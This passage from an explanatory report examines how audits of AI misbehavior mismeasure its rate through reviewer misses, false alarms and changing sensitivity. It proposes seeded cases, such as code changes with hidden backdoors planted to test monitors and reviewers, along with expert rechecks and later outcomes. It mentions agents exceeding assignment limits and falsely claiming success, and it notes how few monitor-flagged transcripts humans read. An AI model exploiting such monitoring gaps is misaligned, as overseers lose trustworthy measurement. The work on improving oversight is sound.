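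### When false alarms push the rate up instead

Misses lower the measured rate only when they outnumber false alarms. In terms of the formula, the measured rate is below the true rate when

*s·p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) < *p*

Subtracting *s·p* from both sides and turning the inequality around gives

(1 − *s*)*p* > (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

The left side is the share of all outputs that are bad but that reviewers pass, and the right side is the share that are acceptable but that reviewers flag.

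Suppose 1% of outputs misbehave and reviewers wrongly flag 2% of the acceptable ones. Those wrong flags make up 0.02 × 0.99, or 1.98%, of all outputs. Missed cases can't exceed 1% of all outputs, even if reviewers miss every bad one, so the audit must overstate the true rate. If reviewers catch 60% of the bad outputs, the audit reports 0.6% + 1.98%, or 2.58%.

According to Dobi and colleagues, missed cases and false alarms cancel out when the true rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that is 2% / (40% + 2%), or about 4.8%. This audit will understate any true rate above 4.8% and overstate any below it. If a model improved from 10% to 1%, the measured rate would go from 7.8%, which is too low, to 2.58%, which is too high. The measured decline would be 67%, compared with a real decline of 90%.

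Falling sensitivity still distorts the trend when the measured rate is too high. In this table, reviewers wrongly flag 2% of acceptable outputs throughout.

| | True rate | Sensitivity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 60% | 2.58% |
| New model, no real change | 1.0% | 42% | 2.40% |
| New model, 40% more misbehavior | 1.4% | 42% | 2.56% |
| New model, half as much misbehavior | 0.5% | 42% | 2.20% |

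In the third row, the measured rate falls slightly even though misbehavior has risen by 40%. In the last row, misbehavior has fallen by 50%, but the measured rate falls by only 15%. False alarms add about two percentage points to every measured rate, so they hide most of any change.

Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on how the auditor reviews outputs. If people only confirm what a classifier has flagged, a false alarm requires both the classifier and the reviewer to be wrong. For example, if the classifier flags 5% of acceptable outputs and reviewers wrongly confirm 4% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.2%. If the true misbehavior rate is 1% and the audit catches 60% of the misbehavior, it would report a rate of about 0.8%, below the true rate.

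An audit that relies on a single AI judge can easily overstate the misbehavior rate instead. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Its judge flags too many violations, so *ScopeBench* also reports an estimate adjusted for the judge's errors. It separately reports the violations that software can verify, which gives a minimum that doesn't depend on the judge.

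### Why sensitivity might rise

Newer models could also be easier to review. A developer might raise reviewers' sensitivity from one version to the next by training the model to produce output that is easier to check, as Kirchner and colleagues did, or by rewarding it for being correct rather than for winning approval, as in one of Wen and colleagues' comparisons.

The measured rate would then make the new model look worse than it is. If sensitivity rose from 42% to 60% while the true rate fell from 1% to 0.7%, an audit without false alarms would report 0.42% both times and would not show the 30% reduction in misbehavior. The developer would have looked better if the outputs had stayed as hard to check, because the measured rate would have fallen to about 0.29%.

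Sensitivity would also rise if models disclosed more of their failures. The 20 models in Feng and colleagues' study admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. If reviewers caught every admitted failure and 40% of the rest, they would catch 94% of the most candid model's failures and 56% of the least candid model's. Even if the two models failed equally often, the most candid one would appear to fail far more often. This applies to wrong or unfinished work. If the misbehavior is a false claim of success, an honest admission removes it, and both the true rate and the measured rate should fall.

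Changes on the reviewers' side can have similar effects. In Shi and colleagues' data, people with either kind of AI help were more than 30 percentage points more accurate on a task about bias, but accuracy on a fact-checking task was 26 points lower when people saw a model's candidate answers. Giving reviewers a new assistant between two audits may therefore raise or lower their sensitivity. Having the same reviewers judge both models' outputs in one shuffled batch, without knowing which model wrote which, would remove this problem, but not differences in how hard the two models' faults are to see.

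### Seeded cases for each model version

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is for an auditor to hide known bad outputs, called seeded cases, among the items under review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the activity of AI agents inside AI companies and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already does this by projecting fake weapon images onto screeners' live X-ray feeds.

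The seeded cases should enter at the start of the process rather than in the reviewers' queue. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, after automated filtering and summarizing. A test that started with those 50 would skip the stages that remove nearly all the transcripts. It would also miss any kind of misbehavior that both the monitors and the reviewers overlook.

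Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Their employer, the AI safety organization Apollo Research, has run similar tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors.

An auditor needs a fair number of seeded cases to detect a drop in sensitivity. A drop from 60% to 42% would be statistically significant about three times in four with 100 cases for each model version, but usually not with 20.

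The cases also need to be about as hard to spot as the model's real faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying subtlety in scientific papers, and nearly every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. An auditor can therefore get almost any sensitivity by choosing easier or harder faults. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the 100 errors planted in psychology papers resemble the errors found in real papers.

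Reusing seeded cases that the auditor already has from an older model will tend to overstate reviewers' sensitivity to the new model's faults. In the illustration with obvious and subtle faults, reviewers catch 60% of a representative set of the old model's faults. An auditor who applied that rate to the 21 faults caught in the new model would estimate 21 / 0.6, or 35 faults in total, when there are 50.

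The overstatement is worse if the auditor took the old cases from earlier audits, because those include only the faults that reviewers caught. Of the 60 caught faults in the illustration, 45 were obvious and 15 subtle. New reviewers would catch about 75% of this set, and the auditor would estimate only 28 faults in the new model. An old set also can't include new kinds of persuasive error that the latest training produced.

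The new model itself is a better source of known failures. The auditor can give it tasks with hidden tests or known answers, keep the outputs that fail, and mix them in with the ordinary outputs that reviewers check. This works only for tasks where software or an answer key can confirm a failure, so the auditor would still have to assume that reviewers catch failures about as well in other work.

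Seeding can also make reviewers more alert. In a second experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, users of a labeling app sorted blood-cell images and got feedback on the third that had known answers. Raising the share of cancerous cells among these known cases from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the other images, which hadn't changed, and increased false alarms. If an auditor seeds heavily for one week to measure sensitivity and then stops, sensitivity may drop again. Seeding every audit at the same low rate would avoid this. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently.

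Statistical methods such as the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) can estimate the true rate from a measured one, but they assume the reference labels are correct and can't fix a sensitivity estimate based on unrepresentative cases.

### Expert review of outputs that passed

An auditor can also look for real misses by having experts check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers passed, with no time limit. If the new model's passed outputs contain more faults than the old model's, or about as many despite a large fall in the measured rate, then the true rate fell less than the measured rate.

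When faults are rare, experts have to recheck many passed outputs to estimate how many faults reviewers missed. In the illustration, reviewers pass 9,979 outputs after training, and 29 of these are bad. A random sample of 500 would contain only one or two bad outputs. If the experts found none, there could still be as many as about 60 among all the passed outputs.

Sampling suspicious outputs more heavily would help. Dobi and colleagues draw posts with a probability that depends partly on a risk score, then weight the results so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate. At Pinterest, this put 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts in each sample. The gain would probably be smaller for outputs that had already passed a review. A risk score that misses the same cases as the reviewers would also rarely select the cases that matter most, so every output needs some chance of selection.

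The experts should work without seeing the earlier verdicts, because the choice of reference can greatly change the result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labeled medical images without AI help. Their accuracy was 60.4% when measured against the dataset's original labels, but 78.4% against a new, independent radiologist reference standard. The second figure excludes 23 images labeled ambiguous under the new standard, which may explain part of the difference.

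### Later outcomes

The third kind of evidence is what happens after an output passes review. Programmers may have to undo a code change, a customer's booking may turn out not to exist, or another team may fail to reproduce a result. These outcomes don't depend on whether the output convinced the reviewer.

An auditor can also use problems found later among the passed outputs to tell which of the illustrated situations applies. When only reviewers' sensitivity falls, missed faults rise from 296 to 479 per 10,000 outputs, so later problems should become about 60% more common even as the measured rate falls by 26%. When training removes mostly obvious faults, missed faults fall from 40 to 29 per 10,000, so later problems should decline by about 28% while the measured rate falls by 65%. If sensitivity stays the same, later problems and the measured rate should fall by the same proportion.

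Records are better evidence here than user complaints, but some faults never cause a recorded problem, and others take months to cause one. Faults in a newer model's outputs have had less time to cause recorded problems, so the auditor should compare the two models over the same length of time after review, such as the first 90 days.
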